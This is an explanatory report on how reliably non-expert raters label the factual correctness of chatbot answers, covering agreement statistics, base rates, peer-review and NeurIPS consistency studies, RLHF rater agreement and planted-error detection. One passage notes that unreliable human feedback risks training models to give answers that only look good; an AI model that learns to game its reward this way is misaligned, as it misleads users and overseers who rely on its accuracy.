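# How reliably non-expert raters can judge the factual correctness of model answers

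## What a correctness label is and how its reliability is measured

A correctness label is a rater's recorded verdict that an AI model's answer is right or wrong. AI companies and researchers collect these labels to train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The raters are often non-experts, who may judge an answer about medicine or tax law without professional knowledge of the subject.

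Reliability is the degree to which independent raters agree on whether an answer is correct, while accuracy is the degree to which their verdicts match the truth. Raters can be reliable without being accurate, for instance when they all miss the same plausible mistake.

### How a rater produces a label

An experiment at Google DeepMind was a realistic version of the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took users' questions to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and the answers it gave in late 2023 and early 2024, and split the answers into sentences. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Each rater completed a short tutorial and had to pass a comprehension quiz.

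The rater then saw the model's answer with one target sentence to judge. For example, if a user asked why some lakes are green and the answer attributed the color to algae that feed on phosphorus and nitrogen, the target sentence might be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters could search the web before choosing a verdict: accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed, or not in need of assessment. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate. They also reported their confidence on a four-point scale. Raters could skip a sentence or reply that they could not assess it, though the researchers asked them to avoid this. They worked through about 25 sentences an hour.

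To score these verdicts, the researchers first reduced them to two categories by counting "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate". They then compared each verdict with a reference answer, the best available truth for that item, which many papers call the gold label. Three people from a separate pool with training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these reference verdicts by hand and found them very accurate. But where the reference was wrong, an untrained rater who gave the right verdict was marked wrong. Individual untrained raters matched the reference 75.1% of the time. Replies of "can't confidently assess" counted as errors, so the figure doesn't separate mistakes from admissions of doubt.

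Some studies give raters the reference answer. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering subjects, paid 16 euros an hour, saw a problem, its reference answer and a model's attempt, and marked whether the attempt was correct. This task is mostly matching the attempt to the reference. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a language model does the matching, because a word-for-word comparison would miss paraphrases and alternative names. Someone who matches answers well may still judge correctness badly with only a search engine. The hard cases for non-expert raters are those where the researcher has a reference answer and the rater does not.

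Developers use the labels mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and for testing. In RLHF, a developer collects people's judgements of a model's answers, trains a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method uses human judgements as a substitute for the truth, and Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback risks rewarding answers that only look good. In testing, developers use the labels to calculate a model's error rate or to check an automatic grader.

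### Measures of agreement and accuracy

The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement:

Pₒ = items on which both judges give the same label ÷ all items

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language research, warns that this figure can overestimate reliability, especially when one label is much commoner than the other. Two judges who both say "right" most of the time will often coincide without having looked at the same evidence, or at any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

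κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. If one judge marks 85% of answers right and the other marks 90% right, they would both say "right" by chance on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of answers and both say "wrong" on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, so Pₑ is 0.78. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, covers three or more judges.

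For scores on a scale, such as marks from 1 to 9, researchers commonly use the intraclass correlation. It rests on a simple model in which each score is the sum of an overall average, the item's own quality and a random error:

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + error variance)

An intraclass correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items and the other 70% comes from the judging. Under this model, the intraclass correlation also equals the correlation between two independent judges' scores for the same item.

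The intraclass correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how much the judges err. If the variance between items is 1 and the error variance is 2, it is 0.33. If the same judges rate items with a variance of only 0.1, it falls to 0.05, even though the error variance is still 2. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) demonstrated this effect on scores for grant proposals at two American funding reviews, one of them run by the National Institutes of Health. The intraclass correlation was clearly above zero over the full range of proposals, but when only about the best two thirds were kept, the standard estimate was exactly zero in both data sets.

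Accuracy needs a reference answer, and for right-or-wrong labels it comes with two error rates:

accuracy = labels that match the reference ÷ all labels

false approval rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

false rejection rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Many papers call the false approval rate the false positive rate. The two error rates should be treated separately because, when a label is used in training, a false approval rewards a mistake and a false rejection penalises a good answer. Researchers can also calculate kappa between a rater and the reference answers, treating the reference as the second judge, in which case kappa measures the rater's accuracy beyond chance.

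### Why rare errors are hard to police

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A rater accepts 40% of the wrong answers (the false approval rate) and rejects 10% of the right ones (the false rejection rate). The rater therefore rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and accepts 81 of the 90 right ones. That makes 87 correct labels out of 100, compared with 90 for someone who approved every answer without reading it.

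Kappa distinguishes this rater from one who approves every answer. The rater marks 85 answers right and 90 truly are, so chance agreement is 0.78, as calculated above. Observed agreement is 0.87, so kappa against the truth is (0.87 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41. For the rater who approves everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

The rater loses on raw accuracy because right answers are so numerous. A 10% false rejection rate, applied to 90 answers, produces more errors than a 60% catch rate, applied to 10 answers, can make up for. In general a rater beats blanket approval only if

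share wrong × catch rate > share right × false rejection rate

When fewer than one in seven answers are wrong, this rater's labels are less accurate than accepting every answer as correct. The labels may still be useful, since only 4 of the 85 approved answers (4.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% before the check. Whether that gain justifies rejecting 9 correct answers depends on how harmful a missed error is, but raw accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally.

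Recent models' error rates fall well within the difficult range. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart released with GPT-5 in August 2025, an AI grader with web access judged 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's factual claims incorrect, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The table shows results for the same imaginary rater at four error rates, including these two.

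| Share of items that are wrong | Rater's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything | Share of rejected items that are really wrong | Kappa against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 85.7% | 0.50 |
| 12.7% | 86.2% | 87.3% | 46.6% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 40.0% | 0.41 |
| 4.5% | 88.7% | 95.5% | 22.0% | 0.27 |

As the model improves, the rater's accuracy rises but their rejections become less trustworthy. When 4.5% of the model's claims are wrong, nearly four in five rejections are of correct claims. The rater's false approval rate also becomes harder to measure, because a sample of 200 claims would contain only about nine wrong ones. Detecting one more of them would change the measured rate by 11 percentage points.

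Published agreement figures show the same effect of base rates. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI models sorted tens of thousands of responses into two categories, one of which covered about 5% of cases. They agreed on 97% of responses, yet kappa was 0.60. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* compares correctness labels from two AI judges, who agreed on 92–99% of answers while kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.97. The lowest kappa came from a run in which few answers were wrong. The gap between agreement and kappa was wider for the human judges in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), where three annotators applying a two-way label had an average pairwise agreement of 0.89 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero.

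Some researchers instead use Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently and is more stable when one label dominates. In *Gold vs. Translation*, AC1 was 0.88 on the same labels that gave a kappa of 0.25. Both values are calculated correctly, but they assume different rates of chance agreement. A reader who sees only one of them, without the share of items in each category, can easily misjudge the annotators. Verbal scales that grade kappa from "poor" to "almost perfect" are of little use when labels are unbalanced, and James, who lists them, notes that their thresholds are not universally accepted.

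### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Reference answers are expensive, and researchers often have only the agreement between raters to go on. Under strong assumptions they can work back from it. Suppose two raters judge a yes/no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They give the same verdict when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So

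agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, solving for p,

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2

The equation has a second solution, below one half, for raters who are usually wrong. Only outside knowledge can exclude it.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students independently labelled 200 factual claims and agreed on 73.0% of them. If the students are equally accurate, the formula gives an accuracy of about 84% each. An AI judge, gpt-5-nano, labelled the same claims and agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%. This third set of labels makes it possible to estimate each rater's accuracy separately. If all errors are independent, the three agreement rates imply an accuracy of about 84% for each student and 89% for the AI judge.

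Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half the claims in a batch are so easy that everyone gets them right, and half are so obscure that everyone guesses. Two raters working separately will agree on all of the easy claims and half of the obscure ones, or 75% in total. The formula turns this into an accuracy of 85%, but their real accuracy is 75%. Shared errors, where many raters make the same mistake on the same item, are a worse problem than guesses, which at least vary between raters. If the obscure claims are false but sound plausible, or if the first search result repeats the mistake, both raters will accept them and agreement will go up. James notes that tight deadlines can have a similar effect, since they push annotators toward superficial judgements and may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons.

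The rate at which two raters agree on yes/no questions puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, whether or not their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The students disagreed on 54 of the 200 claims, so they made at least 54 errors between them, an average of 27 each, and their average accuracy was at most 86.5%. The agreement rate gives no useful lower limit, because claims that both raters get wrong reduce their accuracy but still count as agreement. If the students were both wrong on a fifth of the claims, their average accuracy was 66.5%.

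OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that people independently assessed claims that the company's AI grader had already judged, and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. Errors by either the grader or the people could explain the disagreements. OpenAI staff inspected these and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. By the argument above, the average accuracy of the people and the grader was at most 87.5%, and the people were probably below that average. Because staff inspected only the disagreements, they could not detect claims that both had misjudged.

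### Peer review as a comparison

Direct experiments on people judging model answers are recent, but research on peer review of scientific manuscripts and grant proposals goes back much further. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found 84 studies of reviewer reliability from 1966 to 2008 and combined 48 of them, covering 19,443 manuscripts. Such studies measure reliability with the familiar statistics, kappa and the intraclass correlation. Reviewers are also in a similar position to raters. Both have limited time to judge a confident text whose author may know more about the details, and they usually don't repeat the work behind it.

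Peer reviewers, however, are experts and answer a broader question. Bornmann and colleagues quote a British Academy report that describes peer review as a judgement of the "worth or value" of research by people with demonstrated competence. Two competent people can differ about worth without either being mistaken. Bornmann and colleagues also cite John Bailar's view that too much agreement shows an editor has chosen reviewers with too little diversity, and Liv Langfeldt's view that low agreement may reflect a wide range of expert opinion on the panel. These defences of disagreement mostly don't apply to raters of factual claims. Some claims are ambiguous or disputed, but if one rater marks a date or a dosage right and another marks it wrong, one of them has made an error.

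Peer review also usually lacks a reference answer. Erosheva and colleagues point out that neither grant review nor journal review has an accepted gold standard for quality. Some researchers have used later publications and citations as a substitute, but others object that these don't track novelty and rigour. Much of the peer-review literature therefore measures whether reviewers agree, whereas researchers studying model answers can often check whether raters are right.

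These differences limit how far findings about peer review apply to non-expert raters. Raters will probably agree more on a narrow factual question than on a question of merit, but those without expertise will probably make more errors, including shared ones that agreement statistics cannot detect. A low kappa among a journal's reviewers is good evidence that careful readers of difficult text often reach different verdicts, but it cannot be converted into a false approval rate for non-experts checking a chatbot.

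## How much independent judges disagree

Two scientists who review the same manuscript agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Bornmann and colleagues collected 70 reliability figures from 48 studies and found a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.17 and a mean intraclass correlation of about 0.34. If reviewers recommended half of all manuscripts, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.17 would mean they agreed 58.5% of the time. The two averages come from different sets of figures, so the gap between them doesn't show that verdicts are less reliable than scores.

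The studies' results differed far more than sampling error could explain. To find out why, Bornmann and colleagues tested seven features of the studies that reported intraclass or ordinary correlations. Two mattered: agreement was lower in larger studies and in studies that described the rating scale. Together these features accounted for 86.6% of the variance between studies. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the effect of size to publication bias, since small studies seem to get published only if they find high agreement, and they treat a missing description of the scale as a sign of poor quality. Either explanation would mean that 0.34 is probably too high. A calculation that gave large studies more weight produced 0.23.

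The earlier meta-analysis found no detectable effect of scientific discipline or of hiding authors' names from reviewers. Wang's *A Further Discussion on the Reliability of Manuscript Peer Review*, a later meta-analysis of 49 studies from 1974 to 2022, found almost the same average agreement (a kappa of 0.19 and an intraclass correlation of 0.36), but found that both discipline and blinding mattered. The low agreement is therefore better established than its causes, though the two meta-analyses probably share many studies.

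### Two committees for the same papers

Editors and conference chairs rarely rely on one reviewer, so the reliability of their decisions has to be measured separately from that of individual reviewers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has done this twice. In 2014, its program chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, each with its own reviewers and area chairs. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%).

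These rates need a comparison with chance. If two committees each accepted a random 25% of papers, roughly the 2014 rate, they would split on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them. At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would split on 35.1%. The real committees therefore avoided 31% of the chance disagreement in 2014 and 35% in 2021. This proportion is in effect Cohen's kappa, which can also be written as

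κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0.31 or 0.35 is about twice the average for pairs of journal reviewers, but each NeurIPS decision was based on at least three reviews and a discussion. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores to estimate the same quantity for ICLR, a similar conference, and found 20–25% disagreement from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The method tended to underestimate disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

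The disagreement looks worse among accepted papers. In 2021, one committee would have rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77.3% if papers had been accepted at random. Only 14.9% of the papers that one committee rejected would have been accepted by the other. The 50.6% and 14.9% figures describe the same 203 split decisions, and they differ because far fewer papers were accepted than rejected.

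Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members why the two committees disagreed and received replies about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the member called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Another 45% sided with their own committee and 7% with the other. When the researchers counted neighbouring borderline verdicts as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. Some authors replied in detail only to the more favourable set of reviews, which may have increased the disagreement.

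Other splits arose because one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. These cases are the closest to a rater's task, because the missed problem could be checked. The chairs eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, citing a fatal flaw. On two more papers, the committees disagreed about whether a known flaw was fatal.

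Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score was personal opinion. In their model, a reviewer's score is the sum of the paper's quality (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). After correcting for leniency, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

Even this may be too favourable. If the opinions were independent, averaging three reviews would divide their variance by three, and the averages from two committees would correlate at 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27 ÷ 3) = 0.75. The observed correlation was 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so that the model's figure for paper quality (1.28) also includes their shared opinion. Huang identifies this problem in a similar analysis of ICLR scores, which reviewers could revise after seeing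 each other's reviews. Raters' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of reliability when they have conferred.

### Agreement on weak and strong work

Pier and colleagues had reviewers score 25 grant proposals in a mock version of the review process at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The estimated intraclass correlation was exactly zero, with a confidence interval reaching up to 0.14. This is limited evidence for some critics' claim that peer review is completely arbitrary, because all 25 proposals had already won funding, which put them in roughly the top 18%.

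Erosheva and colleagues wrote their analysis of restricted ranges in reply. Over the full range of proposals, the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was 0.34 at the NIH and 0.37 at the American Institute of Biological Sciences, close to the average for journals. For the mean of three reviewers, it was 0.61 and 0.64. The estimates fell to zero when the researchers kept only about the best two thirds of proposals, but when they kept the worst proposals instead, the estimates did not reach zero until only about 45% remained. Reviewers thus seem to separate bad proposals from mediocre ones more easily than good ones from excellent ones. Part of the drop comes from the method, however, because the researchers chose the subsets using the same scores whose reliability they were measuring.

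In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026), Boudreau reviews 52 published experiments inside working review systems and similarly argues that peer review is more reliable for filtering out unacceptable work than for ranking acceptable work. In studies where two panels reviewed the same grant proposals, the panels mostly agreed on the clearly uncompetitive ones and disagreed near the funding cutoff. In another experiment, researchers took a paper already published in *Nature* and submitted it to 308 biomedical journals. Four accepted it and more than 94% rejected it.

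A high rejection rate is only weak evidence of good filtering. A journal that rejected everything would do even better on the *Nature* test, so the result needs to be compared with the rejection rate for sound, original manuscripts sent to the same journals. Boudreau also acknowledges that the greater agreement on weak work may partly be an effect of the scoring scale. Scores have little room to differ when everyone places a proposal near the bottom.

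Boudreau's survey excludes conference proceedings, so it does not cover the NeurIPS experiments. These experiments support only part of the argument. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 2021 under stricter and looser standards.

| Standard for acceptance | Acceptance rate | Decisions on which committees differ | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
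|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only papers chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Weakest accepted papers removed | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Strongest rejected papers added | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The committees differed on the fewest decisions under the strictest standard because both rejected nearly everything, but this was also where their agreement exceeded chance by the least. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention and had only three in common. This fits Boudreau's account of ranking. But agreement beyond chance did not improve when the standard was looser than the real one, so these data give no sign that the committees were especially good at identifying the weaker papers.

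Cortes and Lawrence found some evidence that reviewers' scores at the 2014 conference predicted how often papers were later cited. After seven years, scores had a weak correlation with citations (0.22) among the rejected papers they could trace, and no significant correlation (0.05) among accepted papers. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which by itself would tend to shrink the correlation. Citations also measure a paper's influence, which is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

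Boudreau also replies to the critics that some disagreement reflects differing expertise. In a 2016 experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, small random differences in how close a proposal was to the reviewer's field changed scores by nearly one point. Specialists may notice different strengths and faults in the same work, whereas non-expert raters have less specialised knowledge that could make them disagree.

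### People comparing model answers

In the early work on RLHF, raters mostly chose the better of several answers. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that the contractors who produced training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the company's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time if they couldn't declare a tie, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26.

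All three figures describe general preference. A rater choosing the better answer weighs accuracy against helpfulness, tone and completeness. Two raters who spot the same factual error may therefore disagree about how much it matters. They may also agree on which answer is better when both contain errors.

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) separated some of these qualities in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, the writer works from a set of retrieved documents. The researchers collected answers of about 250 words on 65 topics, half written by people and half by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 420 raters on Prolific and had five of them compare each of 1,352 pairs of answers. The raters answered seven questions about each pair, including which answer was easier to follow, which explained things in more detail and which was better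 overall.

Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same form and scale as kappa but works with any number of judges, missing labels and ordered categories. Alpha averaged 0.19 across the seven questions. It was highest, at 0.28, for the two questions about how much of the topic a response covered, and lowest, at 0.11, for consistency of style. It was 0.17 for overall quality.

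Some of the disagreement came from poor raters. When the researchers removed roughly the least competent quarter of raters, average alpha rose to 0.41. But the software they used estimates competence largely from how well each person's labels match everyone else's, so removing the low scorers was bound to raise agreement.

The rest came from pairs that were hard to tell apart. On about a fifth of pairs, the five raters reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers then judged 30 of these pairs, and their alpha was 0.03. Their raw agreement was higher than the crowd's, and they more often chose the neutral option, which crowd raters tended to avoid. Expertise did not produce a reliable preference between two nearly equal responses, although it may have helped people recognise that the responses were nearly equal.

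None of the seven questions was about whether a response was true. Even the one labelled "topical correctness" was only about which response better answered the query. The researchers left out factual correctness because judging it would require comparing each response with its sources in detail. Their figures therefore do not measure how well raters agree about facts.

### People judging factual claims

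Raters who judge only facts don't have to weigh one quality against another, but they may still disagree often. The two graduate students described earlier, who labelled 200 factual claims, agreed on 73.0% of them. If they marked about half the claims as correct, their kappa was roughly 0.46, no better than the agreement among OpenAI's contractors on which answer they preferred. If most of the claims were correct, the kappa was even lower. The people who checked ChatGPT's claims for OpenAI agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader at a similar rate, 75%.

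Agreement can be much higher when raters check claims against a document the researcher supplies. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) took 227 responses from 140 conversations in existing test sets and used an AI model to split each response into claims. Three undergraduate linguistics students received the document that went with each response. They could correct the list of claims before giving each claim one of five labels: supported by the document, contradicted by it, lacking evidence, outside the scope of checking (mainly opinions), or an admission that the speaker did not know. Agreement between the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.832.

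This alpha covers only claims that the students had in common. They sometimes divided a response or edited the list of claims differently, and on average two students' lists shared 75% of all the claims that either had listed. The unmatched claims may well have been the difficult ones.

The final set of 888 claims included 418 that the document supported, 213 that lacked evidence, 227 that were out of scope and only eight that the document contradicted. Much of the measured agreement is therefore about whether a statement is an opinion and whether the document mentions it. Eight cases are too few to establish how well the students agreed on contradicted claims. The students also judged whether the document supported a claim, not whether the claim was true, so three careful students would all approve a false claim that appeared in the document.

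### Why some tasks produce more agreement

Lewis and colleagues' students all had the same evidence. Two people who check a claim from memory or with a search engine may disagree because they used different sources, even if they would have read any one source the same way. An answer key leaves even less room for disagreement than shared evidence does, because judges only have to look something up in a list. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and had three AI models decide whether a review had detected each one. The verdicts of any two models correlated at 0.90 or more, which the paper attributes to the objective key. Because the judges were AI models, the figure can't be applied to people.

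A question about truth can also be as open-ended as a question about merit if nobody has the evidence to settle it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on puzzles from the scientists' own papers, including how likely each hypothesis was to be true. AI judges also rated them, using the same scale and instructions. No AI judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any question. Everyone was forecasting, and the judges could weigh the same background knowledge differently.

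The length of the item also affects agreement. A 250-word response can be accurate in one paragraph and wrong in the next, so a rater who has to give one verdict must decide how to combine them. Peer reviewers face a larger version of this problem. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some of the inconsistency at NeurIPS arose because reviewers weighted clarity, originality, rigour and significance differently when they reduced a paper to a single score. Rating a single claim with a defined set of labels mostly avoids this problem.

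Raters in Gienapp and colleagues' study agreed less when they scored single responses than when they compared two. In a smaller trial, raters scored one response at a time on a four-point scale. Even after the researchers removed the weaker raters, alpha was 0.21, about half the level for comparisons. A person scoring a single response has to decide privately what counts as "somewhat detailed", whereas a person comparing two can judge one against the other. Correctness labels are usually given to single answers, so raters need clear definitions as a shared standard.

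Shared training can provide those definitions. The linguistics students spent an hour labelling examples together and watched a 15-minute video before working alone. It may also help if raters have all read the same material. Bornmann and colleagues describe a grant-review trial in which a few paid experts each read every proposal in their subdiscipline. Single readers were much more reliable than ordinary reviewers, and with about four readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the applicants reached 0.88. These readers also had more expertise than ordinary reviewers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading every proposal.

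Agreement also depends on the items being judged, as it did for the grant proposals. Lewis and colleagues' claims fell into three large groups that were often easy to distinguish, while many of Gienapp and colleagues' pairs were nearly equal in quality. The gap between an alpha of 0.17 and one of 0.832 reflects all of these differences together. Neither study varied them one at a time, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the supplied documents.

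Lewis and colleagues also compared their students' final labels with the test sets' original labels, which differed on 26.4% of responses. In 52 of the roughly 60 disagreements, the original annotators had accepted a response that the students marked as unverifiable. The students had found unsupported or contradicted claims in 34 of the 52, and opinions or uncertain statements in the other 18. Lewis and colleagues think that splitting responses into claims may have made the students more careful, but acknowledge that different instructions could also explain the difference. The students' high agreement with one another did not guarantee that another team using different rules would reach the same verdicts.

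## How many errors raters catch, and what expertise and web search add

Raters who agree with one another may all have missed the same mistake. Researchers measure how often people miss mistakes by planting errors in a text and counting the ones readers report.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested its own reviewers with three published reports of randomised trials. Researchers disguised the reports and inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each. They enrolled 607 reviewers and sent them the papers one at a time. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

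Reviewers reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to groups, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, who also found fewer errors overall. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context, as opposed to its conduct.

The small improvement from paper to paper is partly due to reviewers dropping out. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. An earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), shows that reviewers who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed.

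The counts probably understate how many errors reviewers could have found, because some reviewers, as Schroter and colleagues acknowledge, may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper. A reviewer from another of the *BMJ*'s planted-error tests wrote to Times Higher Education that they had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. A researcher counting errors would credit that reviewer with at most three.

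A reviewer can also reach the right verdict without finding most of the errors. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the most appropriate recommendation for all three papers. Of the reviewers who stayed in the trial, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, though they found fewer than three errors on average. If a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of spotting each error, the chance of spotting at least one of nine is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. A false sentence in a model's answer often contains only one error, so a rater with the same ability would have a 29% chance of catching it.

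Reviewers varied more than this calculation assumes. If they all had the same independent chance of catching a given error, their error counts would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, but *Keep calm and carry on* reports 1.9 for the first paper. Some reviewers must have been considerably more able or diligent than others.

The trial was designed mainly to test training. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial, another studied a package based on the same material alone, and a control group received no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the controls. On the third paper, about six months after that, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, and the differences were no longer statistically significant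 after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons.

Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. In the self-taught group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the controls. But all three papers deserved rejection, so the trial gives no false rejection rate and can't show whether trained reviewers had become more discerning or merely harsher.

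Baxt and colleagues had earlier sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript containing deliberate errors. According to Lippert, Callaham and Lo's *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (2011), 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the manuscript's conclusions. This figure is closer to a false approval rate than an average count of errors is, because it measures how many reviewers missed one decisive problem. Some of them may still have rejected the manuscript for other reasons.

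Readers do even worse with errors that nobody planted. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to search for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published paper on stem-cell treatment for heart failure. The paper contained at least 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that could not both be true. For example, it gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, although each patient accounts for 0.5%, and it reported a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 as a change of −29.3. The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none.

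Many of the readers did not follow the instructions. Only 30% later said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables, and many said they had been reading for the conclusions or comparing the treatment groups. The readers also found two discrepancies that the researchers had missed, which shows that a reference list of errors can be incomplete even when its compilers have studied the text at length.

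### False statements in model answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. One answer was genuine, one contained subtle fabrications, and one contained conspicuous ones. The researchers checked the genuine answers against other sources. On Napoleon's height, the genuine answer gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, the subtly false one 5 feet 4 inches, and the conspicuously false one 7 feet 2 inches.

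Nahar and colleagues recruited 507 American adults through Prolific and kept 419 after removing submissions that were incomplete, rushed, inattentive or possibly duplicates. Each person saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated them on a five-point scale from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. About half also saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The researchers report how often participants were correct and how often they were unsure, so the share of wrong judgements is 100% minus those two figures.

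| Kind of answer | Warning | Judged inaccurate | Unsure | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 8.6% | 18.9% | 72.5% |
| Genuine | Yes | 8.0% | 19.9% | 72.1% |
| Subtly false | No | 25.3% | 24.6% | 50.1% |
| Subtly false | Yes | 31.8% | 22.5% | 45.8% |
| Conspicuously false | No | 48.4% | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Conspicuously false | Yes | 57.4% | 19.9% | 22.7% |

Without a warning, participants accepted half of the subtly false answers and more than a quarter of the conspicuously false ones. They rejected 25.3% of subtly false answers but only 8.6% of genuine ones, so they could partly tell the two apart but were reluctant to call answers inaccurate. Nahar and colleagues describe the detection rate as at or below chance, which gives the wrong impression.

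The warning helped participants judge both kinds of false answer and barely changed their verdicts on genuine ones. General suspicion would have made them reject more genuine answers too. But the improvement was small, and warned participants still accepted 45.8% of subtly false answers.

Labels from such raters are more accurate than approving every answer only when errors are common. If we count "unsure" as approval and assume that all the errors are subtle, the rule derived earlier implies that unwarned raters do better only if more than 25% of the answers are wrong. With the warning, the threshold falls to 20%.

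### What expertise adds

Raters can miss an error because they aren't paying attention or because they don't know the subject. Expertise should help more with the second problem, and the available results mostly fit this expectation.

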